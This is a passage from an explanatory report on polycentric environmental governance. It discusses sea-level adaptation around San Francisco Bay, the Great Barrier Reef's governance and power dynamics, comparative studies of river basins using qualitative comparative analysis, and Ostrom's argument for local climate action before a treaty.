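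The state's main incentive is priority for state funding, which goes to projects in approved plans, but the sums so far are small. BCDC expects adaptation around the Bay to cost about $110 billion by 2050, and expects $230 billion in damage if nobody acts. In August 2023, the Ocean Protection Council approved up to $95.9 million in grants for the whole California coast. Bay Area governments had won about $21 million by May 2026, according to Chausson, or about 0.02% of the expected cost of adaptation.

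That money can still help with coordination. In 2025, for example, Ocean Protection Council staff proposed up to $2.6 million for a plan in Santa Clara County, where a wall could do the most damage elsewhere. The Ocean Protection Council (2026) opened funding for carrying out projects only in early 2026, and expects to offer it every year if funds are available.

In September 2026 the governor signed AB 2051, which is meant to coordinate and speed up permits for shoreline projects, according to the Bay Planning Coalition's *AB 2051 Press Release* (2026), which welcomed the law. The law could reduce transaction costs, and respondents to the 2018 survey had listed permits among the obstacles to cooperation. But it does not settle who should lead the work, and in November Agnew (2026) reported in *Who's In Charge of Protecting the Bay Area from Sea Level Rise?* that it was still undecided who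 would coordinate the effort over the coming decades.

SPUR wants the region to consider giving BCDC stronger enforcement powers and creating a regional climate agency with a shared fund. Local governments now compete for state and federal grants, and many critical projects get no money. A shared fund could also compensate towns harmed by a neighbour's seawall, which the current system has no regular way to do.

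Nobody yet knows how much flood damage this cooperation will prevent. The surveys measured opinions and joint activities, the network studies measured links between organisations, and BCDC's counts record early steps under a change of rules. The damage figures from Hummel and colleagues are predictions about walls that may never be built. BCDC could run all the local plans through a similar tide model to see whether they work together and which towns would flood more, while the cities can still change their designs.

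## The Great Barrier Reef

The governments around San Francisco Bay are still building a system for dealing with a changing sea, but Australia already had an internationally praised one for the Great Barrier Reef by 2011. Australia's system then became less effective, although its structure stayed largely in place.

### A park, a state and a World Heritage site

The Reef covers 348,000 square kilometres, about the area of Germany, off the coast of Queensland. After a long campaign against mining and oil drilling there, the federal parliament passed the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Act in 1975. The Act created a federal agency, the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, to manage the park.

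The Authority cannot protect the Reef alone. Queensland's government controls the land along the coast, including the farms whose soil and fertiliser wash into the sea, and it manages most fishing, even inside the park. The state and federal governments have worked together closely since 1979. The Reef has been on the World Heritage List of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, since 1981. The World Heritage Committee cannot give Australia orders, but it can declare the Reef "in danger", which would embarrass the government and worry the tourism industry. Fishers, farmers, tour operators, conservation groups and research institutes also take part through committees, partnerships and joint projects.

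This system's best-known achievement was the 2004 rezoning, which divided the park into eight types of zone for different activities. The rezoning raised the share of the park closed to fishing from less than 5% to about a third and received 19 awards.

### A stable structure that achieved less

Morrison (2017), in *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef*, traced the governance system's structure, effectiveness, and political and economic context from 1975 to the aftermath of the 2016 mass coral bleaching. Most studies of polycentric governance describe a system at a single moment. Morrison drew on in-depth interviews, observation of people at work in the system, organisations' records, and data on population, jobs and the economy.

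Between 1975 and 2011 the participants built a robust set of arrangements that dealt with threats from the sea, the land and the wider world. But Morrison found at least ten types of change that strained the system from 2005 on. Some led to "drift", in which the rules stay the same while conditions change. Others were deliberate and threatened "conversion", in which people redirect a system towards new goals. The 2016 bleaching and pressure from international organisations later brought some realignment.

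For general readers, Morrison described several of these changes in *The Great Barrier Reef's safety net is becoming more complex* (2017):

- Core funding fell behind costs while a mining boom, a growing population and a warming climate gave the agencies more to do.
- The Marine Park Authority lost some of its independence through a series of small steps.
- Queensland repealed laws on coasts and river catchments in 2013, and the federal government dismantled national climate law and policy in 2014.
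- Successive governments announced new laws, funds and plans while they weakened the existing ones.

The new announcements help explain why the decline was hard to see, since the numbers of organisations, programmes and plans were still growing.

Morrison's findings concern changes in rules and agency capacity, and "effectiveness" is partly the researcher's judgement. They do not measure how much coral survived because of any decision. A single case also does not show that a centralised system would have done better. With a single national agency in charge, a government that wanted looser controls would have had only one agency to weaken.

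But the case shows a limit of redundancy. State and federal laws should back each other up, yet both governments cut environmental laws within about a year. Their failures were not independent, unlike those of the regulators in Elinor Ostrom's fishery example, because both governments faced the same mining boom and a similar backlash against conservation.

UNESCO, a centre outside Australia, was less exposed to those pressures, and its involvement made a difference. By 2014 it was considering listing the Reef as "in danger", and it decided against this after Australia produced a long-term plan for the Reef in 2015. However, the plan contained little about climate change, and the Australian government could also influence UNESCO's scrutiny. In 2016 the government persuaded UNESCO to remove the Reef from a report on climate change and World Heritage sites.

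### Three kinds of power

The Reef's history suggests that a list of decision centres reveals little about who gets their way. *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2017) distinguished three kinds of power that such a list can miss, and *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (Morrison and colleagues, 2019) applied them to the Reef.

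| Kind of power | What it consists of | Example from the Reef | How researchers can study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design power | Formal authority to make rules, tax and distribute money | The federal government sets rules for conservation and use of the Reef, in agreement with Queensland | Laws, budgets and staff numbers |
| Pragmatic power | Influence over how people interpret and apply rules from day to day | Officials sympathetic to industry use their discretion to avoid applying rules against new and existing threats | Interviews and long periods of observation |
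| Framing power | The ability to define what the problem is and which responses seem reasonable | Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media present Reef regulation as an obstacle to economic growth | Analysis of speeches, reports and news coverage |

These kinds of power can reinforce one another, as when framing power helped politicians use their design power. According to Morrison and colleagues, the claim that regulation was holding back the economy created public support for repealing laws on coastal development, land clearing and renewable energy.

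Pragmatic power is harder to see because the written rules may look strict. Under a policy introduced in 2012, developers who build on or near the Reef pay into a fund for improving water quality. Morrison says the policy also made it easier to get permission to build. The federal environment department both approved the projects and oversaw the fund. Morrison found no evidence of corruption, but pointed out that most people would see a conflict of interest and that nothing in the policy guarded against undue influence from industry.

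A system can also gain a new centre while a few actors still make the important decisions. In 2018 the federal government gave A$443 million to the Great Barrier Reef Foundation, a small private charity, without a competitive tender. The foundation passed the money on to others for work such as reducing water pollution, controlling coral-eating starfish and testing ways to help corals survive heat. This added an organisation with links to many others, but the federal government had chosen the recipient and agreed on the purposes of the grant, which did not include cutting emissions. Organisations that wanted funding had a reason to keep their work within those purposes.

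Nobody had to abolish the existing bodies for this to happen, whereas reformers in Tanzania and Palau bypassed or displaced local authorities.

Adding forums can cause problems even when nobody is trying to gain control. Morrison, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *Building blocks of polycentric governance*, divided the Reef's governance network into small patterns of links between participants, the forums where they make decisions and the issues they discuss, then compared these patterns over time. They found that new forums can bring in more participants and give specialised issues more attention, but also fragment the system's ability to settle conflicts and adapt to new problems. For instance, a forum on farm runoff and another on ports might each work well, but neither could decide how much combined pollution the Reef can take.

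### Does polycentric theory overlook power?

Morrison and colleagues argue that scholars of polycentric governance have studied its structure far more than the power relations within it. When a system fails, researchers often add "lack of political will" to their explanation as an afterthought. If this criticism is right, a researcher could use Carlisle and Gruby's list of conditions to find several independent centres with forums and shared rules, but miss that one participant controls the money.

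Earlier scholars paid some attention to power. Elinor Ostrom warned that local elites may bend rules to their advantage, and Carlisle and Gruby's conditions include holding decision-makers to account. A defender of the theory could also argue that the Reef became less polycentric when the Authority lost some of its independence. That argument is fair if researchers assess independence before they look at the outcome, as with coordination.

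Unequal power is a problem in every form of government, and Morrison and colleagues accept that polycentric systems are as vulnerable to it as others. They argue more specifically that the complexity of polycentric systems makes power harder to observe. The Reef case supports this claim, since new programmes there drew attention away from cuts to old ones.

Power can also help a system reach its goals. Morrison and colleagues cite research on energy and climate policy in Denmark, Brazil, Bangladesh and China, where successful polycentric approaches relied on a central government willing to tax, regulate and invest. In Brazil, technical experts on river committees used climate information to restrain politicians and business interests. Morrison and colleagues therefore do not recommend simply taking power away from the strongest participants. They suggest that highly decentralised arrangements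 may suit familiar problems with an agreed solution, while new and contested problems may need more central control.

Morrison and colleagues' three categories of power are hard to test because almost any disappointing result can be attributed to someone's framing or discretion after the event. To test the idea, researchers would have to identify in advance who holds each kind of power, predict whose preferences will win, and check the prediction over many years. They acknowledge that researchers still need better methods for tracking power over time and separating its causes from its effects.

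### Coral cover and bleaching up to 2026

Corals get most of their food from algae that live in their tissue. When the water is too warm for too long, they expel the algae and turn white, or bleach, and many then die. Mass bleaching was extremely rare before the 1990s, but the Reef had six mass bleaching events between 2016 and 2025. A smaller, regional event followed in early 2026.

The Australian Institute of Marine Science surveys the Reef every year and estimates the share of its surface covered by living hard coral. Xinhua's *Late monsoon gives Great Barrier Reef reprieve from coral bleaching* (2026) reports the latest results, from 121 reefs. The 2024 figures come from the institute's earlier surveys.

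| Region | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | about 40% | 30.0% | 35.1% |
| Central | about 33% | 28.6% | 31.6% |
| Southern | about 39% | 26.9% | 26.4% |

Coral cover recovered somewhat in the north and centre in 2026, while the small decline in the south was within the margin of error. All three regions remained below their 2024 levels. The recovery was partly due to luck, because a late monsoon brought clouds that cooled the water and probably limited the bleaching. Fast-growing corals can also raise total cover quickly without restoring the earlier mix of species.

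The latest figures soon became part of a dispute about farming. Activists had put up billboards in South Korea accusing Australian beef producers of destroying the Reef. *Official reports tell different story on reef health to anti-beef activism campaigns* (Nason, 2026), an article in a beef industry publication, responded by citing official reports of rising coral cover and better water quality. But Mike Emslie, who leads the institute's monitoring, warned in the same month that the Reef's capacity to recover was limited. The activists and the industry were both using framing power, and a single good year gave the industry evidence to use.

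In July 2026 the Reef again avoided an "in danger" listing. The draft decision called for Australia to be more ambitious on climate change and do more on water quality (SBS News, *Great Barrier Reef avoids 'in danger' listing*, 2026). It also recognised that Australia was working on both problems and on sustainable fishing (South China Morning Post, *Australia’s Great Barrier Reef avoids ‘in danger’ listing by Unesco*, 2026). The United Nations had expressed "utmost concern" about mass bleaching (CNA, *Great Barrier Reef at risk of 'collapse', scientists warn*, 2026).

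Morrison wrote in 2017 that a listing seemed inevitable without real reform, but nine years later it has not happened. The decision alone does not show whether Australia did enough to satisfy the committee or whether its diplomacy worked.

### What local decisions can change in a warming sea

No marine park can stop the ocean warming that causes bleaching, which gives defenders of the Reef's managers a strong reply to critics. Corals are declining under many kinds of government. GCRMN's *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026), which summarizes the largest assessment yet by a global monitoring network, reports that hard coral cover worldwide has fallen by 9.5% from its 1980–2009 level, mainly because of human-caused climate change. Only emissions cuts by many countries can address that cause.

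Coral cover is therefore a poor measure of how well the Reef's governance works, because the Authority can't control the marine heatwaves and cloudy monsoons that affect corals. Local decisions do affect the other pressures on corals and their chances of recovering between heatwaves. Polluted water and the loss of seaweed-eating fish, for example, helped seaweed replace coral on many Caribbean reefs after a die-off of sea urchins.

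Water quality is a clearer test because the Australian and Queensland governments set numerical targets. They aimed to cut the dissolved nitrogen that human activity adds to rivers flowing to the Reef by 60% by 2025, and the fine sediment by 25%. According to their report card for 2019, nitrogen had fallen by about 25% since 2009 and sediment by about 15%. At the same average pace, nitrogen would have fallen by about 40% by 2025. Water quality can therefore improve, as the beef industry's supporters say, while pollution remains well above the target.

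These percentages are also modelled estimates of how changes in farming practice would affect pollution under average weather. Scientists assume average weather because a wet year can wash far more soil and fertiliser into the sea than a dry one. The percentages are therefore good evidence that farmers are adapting, but weaker evidence that the water around the corals is cleaner.

Fishing rules have had clearer physical effects. After the 2004 rezoning, researchers found more and larger coral trout, a popular catch, on reefs closed to fishing than on reefs that stayed open. In 2023 the federal and Queensland governments agreed to end commercial gillnet fishing in the Reef's waters by mid-2027, which should reduce accidental deaths of dugongs and turtles.

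Local decisions also affect coastal development. In 2015, while UNESCO was considering the "in danger" listing, the federal government banned new port dredging projects from dumping spoil in the marine park. Queensland then limited major port expansion to four existing ports. These rules, adopted under close UNESCO scrutiny, reversed part of the earlier weakening.

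## Studies that compare many river basins

In a single case, such as the Great Barrier Reef or the Colorado, it is hard to separate the effect of governance from the effect of a mining boom, a drought or an old treaty. Some researchers have therefore compared dozens of river basins to find out whether those with many well-coordinated decision centres generally do better. They know far less about each basin than Blomquist knew about southern California's groundwater, but they can look for patterns that no single case would reveal.

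Studies that compare many river basins are the strongest evidence that polycentric governance helps societies adapt, but how much they show depends on what the researchers counted as "polycentric" and as "adaptation".

### A hundred experts and 29 basins

The best-known comparison came from Twin2Go, a project that the European Commission supported from 2009 to 2011 to combine the results of earlier research on rivers in Europe, Latin America, Africa and Asia. According to Twin2Go's *Final Publishable Summary Report* (2011), more than a hundred experts on 29 basins attended workshops or sent in information between March and June 2010. They included scientists, officials, staff of river basin organisations, and people from businesses and NGOs. Where a river crosses a border, each case covers only one country's part of it, so the Rhine in these studies is the Dutch Rhine.

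The experts filled in a questionnaire about each basin's governance system (laws, the distribution of authority, coordination between agencies), context (such as water availability and corruption) and performance. Performance included the response to climate change, environmental management, public participation, the state of the river's wildlife and water, and progress on drinking water and sanitation. For most items the experts chose from fixed scores, but some figures on context and performance came from international statistics. The project team then adjusted the answers to make them more consistent across basins.

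The team combined related items into broader scores, then looked for links between the scores by checking hypotheses case by case, running regressions that accounted for context, and sorting the basins into tables. Basins where many bodies shared power and coordinated well had higher scores for adapting to climate change. Their water management was also more transparent, inclusive and efficient in practice. Access to drinking water and sanitation, however, seemed to depend on a country's general development rather than on how it governed its rivers.

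Pahl-Wostl, Lebel and colleagues (2012) published the main academic analysis of the 29 basins, *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity*. They concluded that polycentric systems performed better in diverse contexts, while legal frameworks had a weaker influence that varied more with context. The response to climate change was strongly related to polycentric governance and to innovative ways of dealing with uncertainty, such as planning for several possible futures.

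Pahl-Wostl and Knieper followed this up in 2014 with a study of 27 basins that compared types of governance system. Pahl-Wostl, in *From Panaceas Towards a Diagnostic Approach in Water Governance and Management*, a set of lecture slides, lists three types that the data confirmed:

| | Polycentric | Fragmented | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of formal power | High | High | Low |
| Functions and resources spread over several levels | High | High | Low |
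| Coordination between levels of government | High | Low | Low |
| Coordination between agencies at the same level | High | Low | Low |
| Performance | High | Low | Low |
| Typical basins | Rhine (Netherlands), Thames (UK) | Brahmaputra (India), Cauca (Colombia) | Amudarya (Uzbekistan), Baker (Chile) |

The polycentric and fragmented basins spread power equally widely and differ only in coordination. Having many centres of power therefore brought no advantage by itself. Pahl-Wostl adds that attempts to decentralise often seem to end in fragmentation, a risk for governments that hope to become polycentric by handing tasks to local bodies.

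The table has no column for a well-coordinated centralised system. The slides label the centralised type "rent seeking", meaning that people use political power to enrich themselves or their allies. Evidence from these basins can therefore show that polycentric governance works better than rent-seeking centralised governance, but not that it works better than a competent national agency.

The typical polycentric basins are in two rich countries with little corruption. The Twin2Go team accounted for income and corruption, and Pahl-Wostl reports that corruption mattered more than income. But with fewer than 30 basins, it is hard to tell whether the Rhine does well because of its governance or because the Netherlands is rich, has little corruption and has centuries of experience with floods.

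Da Silveira and Richards (2013) compared two rivers in more detail, the Rhine and the Pearl River in southern China. According to a review by Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, the pair found that dispersed authority was not adaptive without effective ways to coordinate and exchange information, and that having many centres did not automatically lead to experimentation. This agrees with the contrast between polycentric and fragmented basins, although the Rhine and the Pearl differ in much more than coordination.

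### How qualitative comparative analysis works

The 2014 study and several later ones used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, whereas an ordinary regression estimates how much each factor contributes on average. QCA suits river basins because local control may help only where there is also money, and because different basins may succeed in different ways.

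A researcher starts by sorting the cases into a "truth table" with one row for every possible combination of conditions. In this invented example there are 15 basins and two conditions:

| Many decision centres | Good coordination | Basins | Basins that adapted well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | – |
| No | No | 5 | 2 |

"Consistency" is the share of basins with a given combination that adapted well. For the combination of many centres and good coordination, it is 5/6, or 0.83. Researchers commonly accept a combination as sufficient for success if its consistency is at least 0.8, so this one qualifies. "Coverage" is the share of all successful basins that had the combination. Five of the eight basins that adapted well had this one, so its coverage is 5/8, or 0.63.

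To test whether a condition is necessary, the researcher looks at what share of the successful cases had it. Six of the eight successful basins had many centres, which gives a necessity score of 0.75. This is below the usual threshold of 0.9, so having many centres would not count as necessary.

No basin in the example combined few centres with good coordination, so that row is empty and the result depends on what the researcher assumes about it. If she makes no assumption, her result is that many centres together with coordination lead to success. If she assumes that a coordinated basin with few centres would also succeed, the number of centres becomes irrelevant, and the same observations give the result that coordination leads to success.

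Real basins are rarely all one thing or the other, so most of these studies use a "fuzzy" version of QCA that gives each basin a score between 0 and 1. If *x* is a basin's score on a combination of conditions and *y* its score on the outcome, then:

- consistency = sum of the smaller of *x* and *y* for every basin ÷ sum of all *x*
- coverage = sum of the smaller of *x* and *y* for every basin ÷ sum of all *y*

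For example, one basin might score 0.8 for polycentric governance and 0.6 for adaptation, and another might score 0.4 and 0.7. The lower score is 0.6 in the first basin and 0.4 in the second, and these add up to 1.0. Consistency is this sum divided by the total of the governance scores, 1.0/1.2, or 0.83. Coverage is the same sum divided by the total of the adaptation scores, 1.0/1.3, or 0.77.

Neither measure is a test of statistical significance. If one of the five successes in the top row had been a failure, consistency would have dropped to 0.67 and the finding would have disappeared. Many published results rest on rows with only one or two cases.

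### What went into the scores

In *A Comparative Analysis of Water Governance, Water Management, and Environmental Performance*, Knieper and Pahl-Wostl (2016) turned the Twin2Go answers into a score for polycentric governance. They grouped seven items under three headings: distribution of power, coordination between levels of government, and coordination between agencies at the same level. The overall score is the midpoint between the average of the three heading scores and the lowest of them.

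Coordination makes up two of the three parts, and one low part pulls the whole score down. Suppose a basin scores a perfect 1.0 for distributing power but only 0.2 and 0.3 for the two kinds of coordination. Its score is 0.35, halfway between the average of the three parts (0.5) and the lowest part (0.2). Because that is below 0.5, the basin is classed as not polycentric, even if it has many independent centres.

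The main finding of the Twin2Go studies is partly circular because their definition of polycentric governance includes coordination. A basin whose many bodies fail to coordinate is classified as fragmented, so its failure counts against fragmentation rather than against having many centres. One of the seven items used to score polycentricity also concerns technical capacity, so a basin with skilled staff scores as more polycentric.

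The circularity is only partial, however, because well-coordinated basins could have adapted no better than the others. The studies support a conditional claim, that governance with many centres works well if the centres coordinate. They don't show how often the centres manage to coordinate or what resources this takes.

Another problem is that the performance ratings include participation and good governance in practice, which overlap with the governance features meant to explain them. Often the same experts rated both governance and performance, and someone who admires how the Dutch run the Rhine may rate both its coordination and its climate adaptation highly. Most importantly, the experts rated how well each basin was responding to climate change but did not measure whether farmers used less water in a drought or floods did less damage, so this is mainly evidence about rated adaptive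 capacity.

### Well-managed rivers and healthy rivers

The data also include ratings of the rivers' environmental condition. Pahl-Wostl and colleagues (2012), however, found no clear link between these ratings and governance, and several rivers in good condition were in places with poor governance.

Knieper and Pahl-Wostl tried to explain this by testing separately whether polycentric governance goes with good water management and whether good management goes with a healthy river. They dropped one of the 29 basins for lack of data and added the American part of the Rio Grande. They defined good management as responding well to pollution incidents, monitoring water quality and weather, and understanding the groundwater, and a healthy river as one with clean water and a rich variety of aquatic life.

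Polycentric governance was sufficient for good management when combined with high income and little corruption, but not on its own. The combination had a consistency of 0.88 and a coverage of 0.69. The basins with this combination were the Rhine, Thames, Elbe, Norrström in Sweden, Upper Guadiana in Spain and Rio Grande. Four others were managed fairly well without it, including the Cauca in Colombia, which is Pahl-Wostl's example of a fragmented system.

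Good management did not reliably lead to a healthy river. River health depended most on how much pressure human use put on the basin, which the researchers judged from farmland, population, economic development and changes to the river's natural flow. None of the eight basins under low pressure was well managed, yet seven were in good condition, compared with nine of the 21 under high pressure. Chile's Baker, a typical low performer in the table of governance types, was one of the healthy rivers.

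Societies tend to build up water management after they have damaged a river, so good management often appears where the damage is greatest. This pattern does not show that bad management is good for rivers. The Rhine, Thames and Elbe were all in fairly good condition despite very heavy use, and Knieper and Pahl-Wostl suggest that advanced management may have helped. But they could not explain why the Norrström, with similar pressure and management, was in worse condition. They recommend that future studies measure whether a river is improving or deteriorating, instead of its condition at one moment.

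The Upper Guadiana shows that good management does not guarantee good results. It belongs to the small group of well-managed polycentric basins, but irrigation has drained much of its groundwater. Pahl-Wostl's slides include a photograph of a boat that reminds visitors of the water and fishery that used to be there. A later comparison of 41 cases classifies the basin as a failure.

### Three routes to success in 41 cases

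That later comparison measured results more directly. In *Successful water governance pathways across problem contexts*, Bilalova, Jager and colleagues (2025) took their cases from published research and counted a case as a success if governance had made water use more sustainable and freshwater ecosystems healthier. They studied 20 cases of groundwater overuse by farms and 21 cases of pollution in rivers, lakes and other surface water.

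They did not measure polycentric governance as such. They scored decentralisation and coordination separately, which avoids the circularity in the Twin2Go scores. Their other conditions were:

- governance capacity, meaning enough money, staff, skills and knowledge to carry out policy
- fit, meaning rules that match the area, speed and workings of the natural system
- participation by people outside government in decisions
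- adaptiveness, meaning flexible decisions that draw on scientific and local knowledge.

The article's text reports 18 successes in one place and 17 in another. The case list in its appendix confirms that there were 17: ten pollution cases and seven groundwater cases.

Governance capacity came closest to being necessary for success. Fifteen of the 17 successes had it, which gives it a necessity score of 0.88 (the text gives 0.89), just under the usual threshold of 0.9. Decentralisation had the same score, but this means much less, because 30 of the 41 cases were decentralised and 15 of those failed.

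Bilalova and colleagues found three routes to success, and capacity is part of all of them:

| Route | Conditions | Where it worked | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | Capacity, no decentralisation | Pollution | Singapore, Tlaxcala (Mexico) |
| Participation | Capacity, participation, adaptiveness | Pollution | St. Lawrence River (Canada), Mersey (UK) |
| Coordinated decentralisation | Capacity, decentralisation, coordination, fit, adaptiveness | Pollution and groundwater | Tuppal Creek (Australia), nine cases in all |

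Together the routes have a consistency of 0.98 and a coverage of 0.67. Of the 17 successful cases, 14 followed at least one of the routes, and no failed case followed any.

The route through coordinated decentralisation most resembles polycentric governance. It has the highest coverage, at 0.45, and is the only route that any groundwater case followed. The route through central control covers only two cases, but they show centralised governance that works, which was missing from the Twin2Go types.

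The two places had different problems, which may explain the difference. In Tlaxcala the main problem was sewage from towns, which the state could deal with by paying for treatment plants. Industry, towns and farms all polluted the St. Lawrence, two governments were responsible for it, and local communities took part in the clean-up. A single authority with money can handle a problem like Tlaxcala's more easily than one like the St. Lawrence's.

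Tlaxcala appears in the data a second time, as a failure in which authority was decentralised but capacity was missing. The two entries suggest that giving towns a task without the means to carry it out can produce worse results than leaving it with the state.

Counting the cases in the appendix by form of governance and by capacity makes the pattern easier to see. Each cell gives the number of successes out of the number of cases:

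| | With capacity | Without capacity | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised, well coordinated | 10 of 11 | 2 of 4 | 12 of 15 |
| Decentralised, poorly coordinated | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 15 |
| Not decentralised | 2 of 2 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 11 |
| All | 15 of 18 | 2 of 23 | 17 of 41 |

The right-hand column seems to strongly support polycentric governance. Decentralised systems that coordinated well succeeded in 12 of 15 cases, four times as often as those that coordinated poorly, and centralised systems rarely succeeded. These results agree with those from Twin2Go, even though different people gathered the data in a different way.

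The other columns make the comparison with centralised systems much less impressive. Nine of the 11 centralised cases lacked capacity, and all nine failed, but so did all ten decentralised cases that lacked both capacity and good coordination. The two centralised systems with capacity both succeeded. Two cases are too few to show that central control works as well as coordinated decentralisation, but they are the only evidence available, so the data give no good reason to think it works worse. The comparison can't be made for groundwater, because the sample has no centralised groundwater system with capacity.

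Coordination still seems to help when capacity is equal. Among high-capacity cases, ten of the 11 with coordination succeeded, compared with three of the five without it. Among low-capacity cases, two of the four with coordination succeeded, compared with none of the ten without it. Capacity and coordination also tend to occur together, perhaps because agencies with enough staff can spare people for meetings, so their effects may be hard to separate in practice.

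### How firm the 41 cases are

Every case on the participation route was decentralised. Bilalova and colleagues could leave decentralisation out of that route's conditions only by assuming that certain combinations of conditions, which no case displayed, would also have succeeded. Decentralisation remains a condition in the stricter analysis in their appendix, which makes no such assumptions. The assumptions may be right, but the cases do not show that participation works without decentralisation.

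Two cases with the same pattern of conditions also had opposite outcomes. A river restoration project in Incheon, South Korea, succeeded, while a set of clean-up plans for the Great Lakes failed, although both were decentralised and well coordinated but lacked capacity. Something outside the seven conditions must have caused the difference.

Bilalova and colleagues began with 223 cases from a review of 165 studies, narrowed them to those about the two problems, and kept the ones with the most complete information. Only ten had all the necessary information, so they filled the gaps in the others from expert surveys and further reading. Well-documented cases may not be typical, since researchers tend to write at length about basins where something remarkable happened.

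Whoever wrote the original study decided whether a project was a success or a failure. These writers used different standards, and Bilalova and colleagues warn that they may have favoured findings that confirmed their existing beliefs. A writer who considers a project a success may also describe its coordination more positively, which would unintentionally make the link between coordination and success look stronger.

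Even so, this is better evidence about results than the Twin2Go ratings, because it is based on reported improvements in rivers. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because cleaning up a polluted river does not show whether the same system would respond quickly to an unprecedented drought.

### What 179 studies add up to

Single case studies still make up most of the research on polycentric governance. Baldwin and colleagues found 179 empirical articles published between 2006 and 2020. Many used the term only as a label or a recommendation, so the review focuses on 112 articles that studied polycentric governance itself or tried to explain how it works.

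About half of the 112 studies assessed whether polycentric governance led to good outcomes, with mixed results. Many studies of natural resources found that it could improve adaptive capacity or the sustainable use of a resource, though often only partly or only where the centres had effective ways to coordinate. Others found it ineffective or harmful. A substantial number of studies from poorer countries raised the same concern as in Tanzania and Palau, that reforms made in the name of polycentric governance can weaken the authority of local users. Some European studies of water policy found that wider participation made decisions more legitimate but also slower and more expensive.

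The review also sorted the findings by the advantages and disadvantages that theorists had predicted:

| Predicted effect | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Experiments and learning | Nearly a dozen studies found them, but at least five warned that they are not automatic |
| Higher transaction costs | At least a dozen studies found them, while a few found savings |
| Unclear accountability | At least eight studies |
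| Exclusion of marginalised groups | At least seven studies |
| Manipulation by powerful participants | At least four studies, while at least two found some protection against it |
| A growing stock of solutions over the long term | No study tested this directly |

These counts show that each effect occurs somewhere, but not how common it is, because researchers picked cases they found interesting and reported the features they noticed. If a dozen studies mention transaction costs and four mention manipulation, that may be because costs are easier to observe.

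Baldwin and colleagues wanted to compare the cases systematically but had to give up because many articles did not clearly identify the outcome to be explained or the factors supposed to explain it. Only 33 stated explicit hypotheses or propositions. Without a prediction made in advance, almost any result can seem to fit the theory.

A few studies help explain when polycentric governance works. One found that it coped better with changes in water supply than with changes in energy prices. Another found that it worked well when national and local policies conflicted, but less well for problems that crossed boundaries between governments at the same level. San Francisco Bay has this kind of boundary problem, because one city's sea wall can cause flooding in another city.

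The most serious limitation of these studies for judging adaptation is the short time they cover. Most studies in the review covered two years or less, but California's groundwater users took sixteen years to settle one lawsuit, and the Great Barrier Reef's governance system looked healthy for three decades before it weakened. A two-year study of either could have reached the opposite conclusion from a longer one. The Twin2Go data have the same limitation, since the experts rated each basin only in 2010.

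Longer studies tend to be more informative. The review describes work by Barnett and Anderies, who compared the history of Maine's lobster fishery with that of a fishery in Nova Scotia, Canada. In Maine, fishers could change the rules after seeing how they worked. In Nova Scotia this feedback was weaker, and the governance system declined over time. Two fisheries prove little on their own, but researchers can use this kind of comparison to see whether people change their rules over time, which they can't see from a single year's score.

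## Climate adaptation by cities and national governments since 2009

In nearly every river basin compared so far, a national government could pass laws that water users had to obey. No authority has that power over countries, so climate policy depends on treaties that governments can leave and on what countries, states and cities choose to do.

### Ostrom's case for acting before a treaty

In 2009 governments failed to agree on a binding climate treaty in Copenhagen. Elinor Ostrom argued in a World Bank paper that year, and again in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), that smaller units should act without waiting for such a treaty.

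Ostrom was replying to the standard theory of collective action. Everyone benefits from lower emissions, even those who do nothing to lower them, so the theory predicts that each country or city will leave the work to others (free-riding) unless an outside authority forces it to act. Ostrom thought this too pessimistic, since many small and medium-sized groups had managed shared resources without such force. Cutting emissions also has local benefits, such as lower heating bills, cleaner air and less traffic. People contribute more readily when they trust others to do the same, and Ostrom expected that trust to grow more easily in small and medium-sized units with good links between them. Many units could also experiment in parallel.

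Ostrom's examples included 1,026 American mayors who had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels, and ten eastern states that auctioned emission permits to power companies. At Oberlin College in Ohio, a trial of feedback, education and incentives had reduced electricity use in dormitories by 32%. These examples were mostly promises or small trials, and she conceded that they had not yet produced a major reduction in emissions worldwide.

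She also considered five objections:

- **Leakage.** Strict rules in one place may move emissions to another, as when a factory relocates or farmers displaced by a tree-planting project clear forest elsewhere.
- **Inconsistent rules.** A firm with a new clean technology may find that it fits the rules in too few places to repay the investment.
- **Poor certification.** One study of 93 carbon-saving projects found that most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each.
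- **Gaming.** Makers of refrigerants could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a by-product, HFC-23, as from selling the refrigerants. Some firms appear to have made the gas mainly to collect the credits.
- **Free-riding.** Many governments and companies were still increasing their emissions and had no policy to reduce them.

The evidence on certification and gaming came from the Clean Development Mechanism, which was created by a global treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, so these problems count against central schemes too. Leakage and free-riding weaken Ostrom's position more because they grow when some jurisdictions act and others don't. She replied that some participants would try to free-ride under a treaty as well. She still considered a treaty a major and necessary step, but wrote that doing nothing until one existed "maximizes the risk involved for everyone".

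### Why adaptation is different

Ostrom was writing about emissions, but local governments have a stronger reason to act alone on adaptation. Suppose a city with 0.1% of the world's at-risk property can spend $10 million on a project that prevents $20 million of climate damage. If the project cuts emissions, the benefit is spread across the world and the city gains only $20,000. If it is a storm drain, the city gains nearly all of the $20 million, largely regardless of whether other cities build drains too.

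Some local adaptation harms neighbours, as when sea walls in San Francisco Bay push water onto nearby towns, but a more common difficulty is that the places in danger may lack money and expertise. In *Adaptation*, a chapter in a book edited by Jordan, Huitema and colleagues (2018), Biesbroek and Lesnikowski cite research from Finland, Italy and Sweden, where local climate work tended to start without enough staff or money if the central government had not required it. Large cities could make up the difference from their own taxes and networks of experts. Private investors rarely help, because a sea wall protects everyone behind it and earns no income.

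Adaptation is also harder to compare across places than emissions cuts are. Governments can count emissions in tonnes, but they have no common unit for harm avoided, and a city never finishes adapting. This weakens the case for learning from parallel experiments, because a city can't easily tell which of its neighbours' experiments succeeded.

### A system that exists mainly in rich countries

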